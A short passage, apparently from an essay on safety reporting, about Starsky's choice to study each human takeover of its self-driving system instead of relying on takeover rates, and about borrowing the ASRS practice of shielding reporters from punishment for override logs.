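Starsky decided to stop treating its takeover rate as a summary of safety. Its engineers would instead examine each takeover to learn from it, and would compare rates only between runs in similar conditions. The ASRS goes further by separating the people who collect reports from those who can punish the reporter. A company can do something similar with override logs by giving engineers the time, place and circumstances of each override but withholding the operator's name from the operator's manager.
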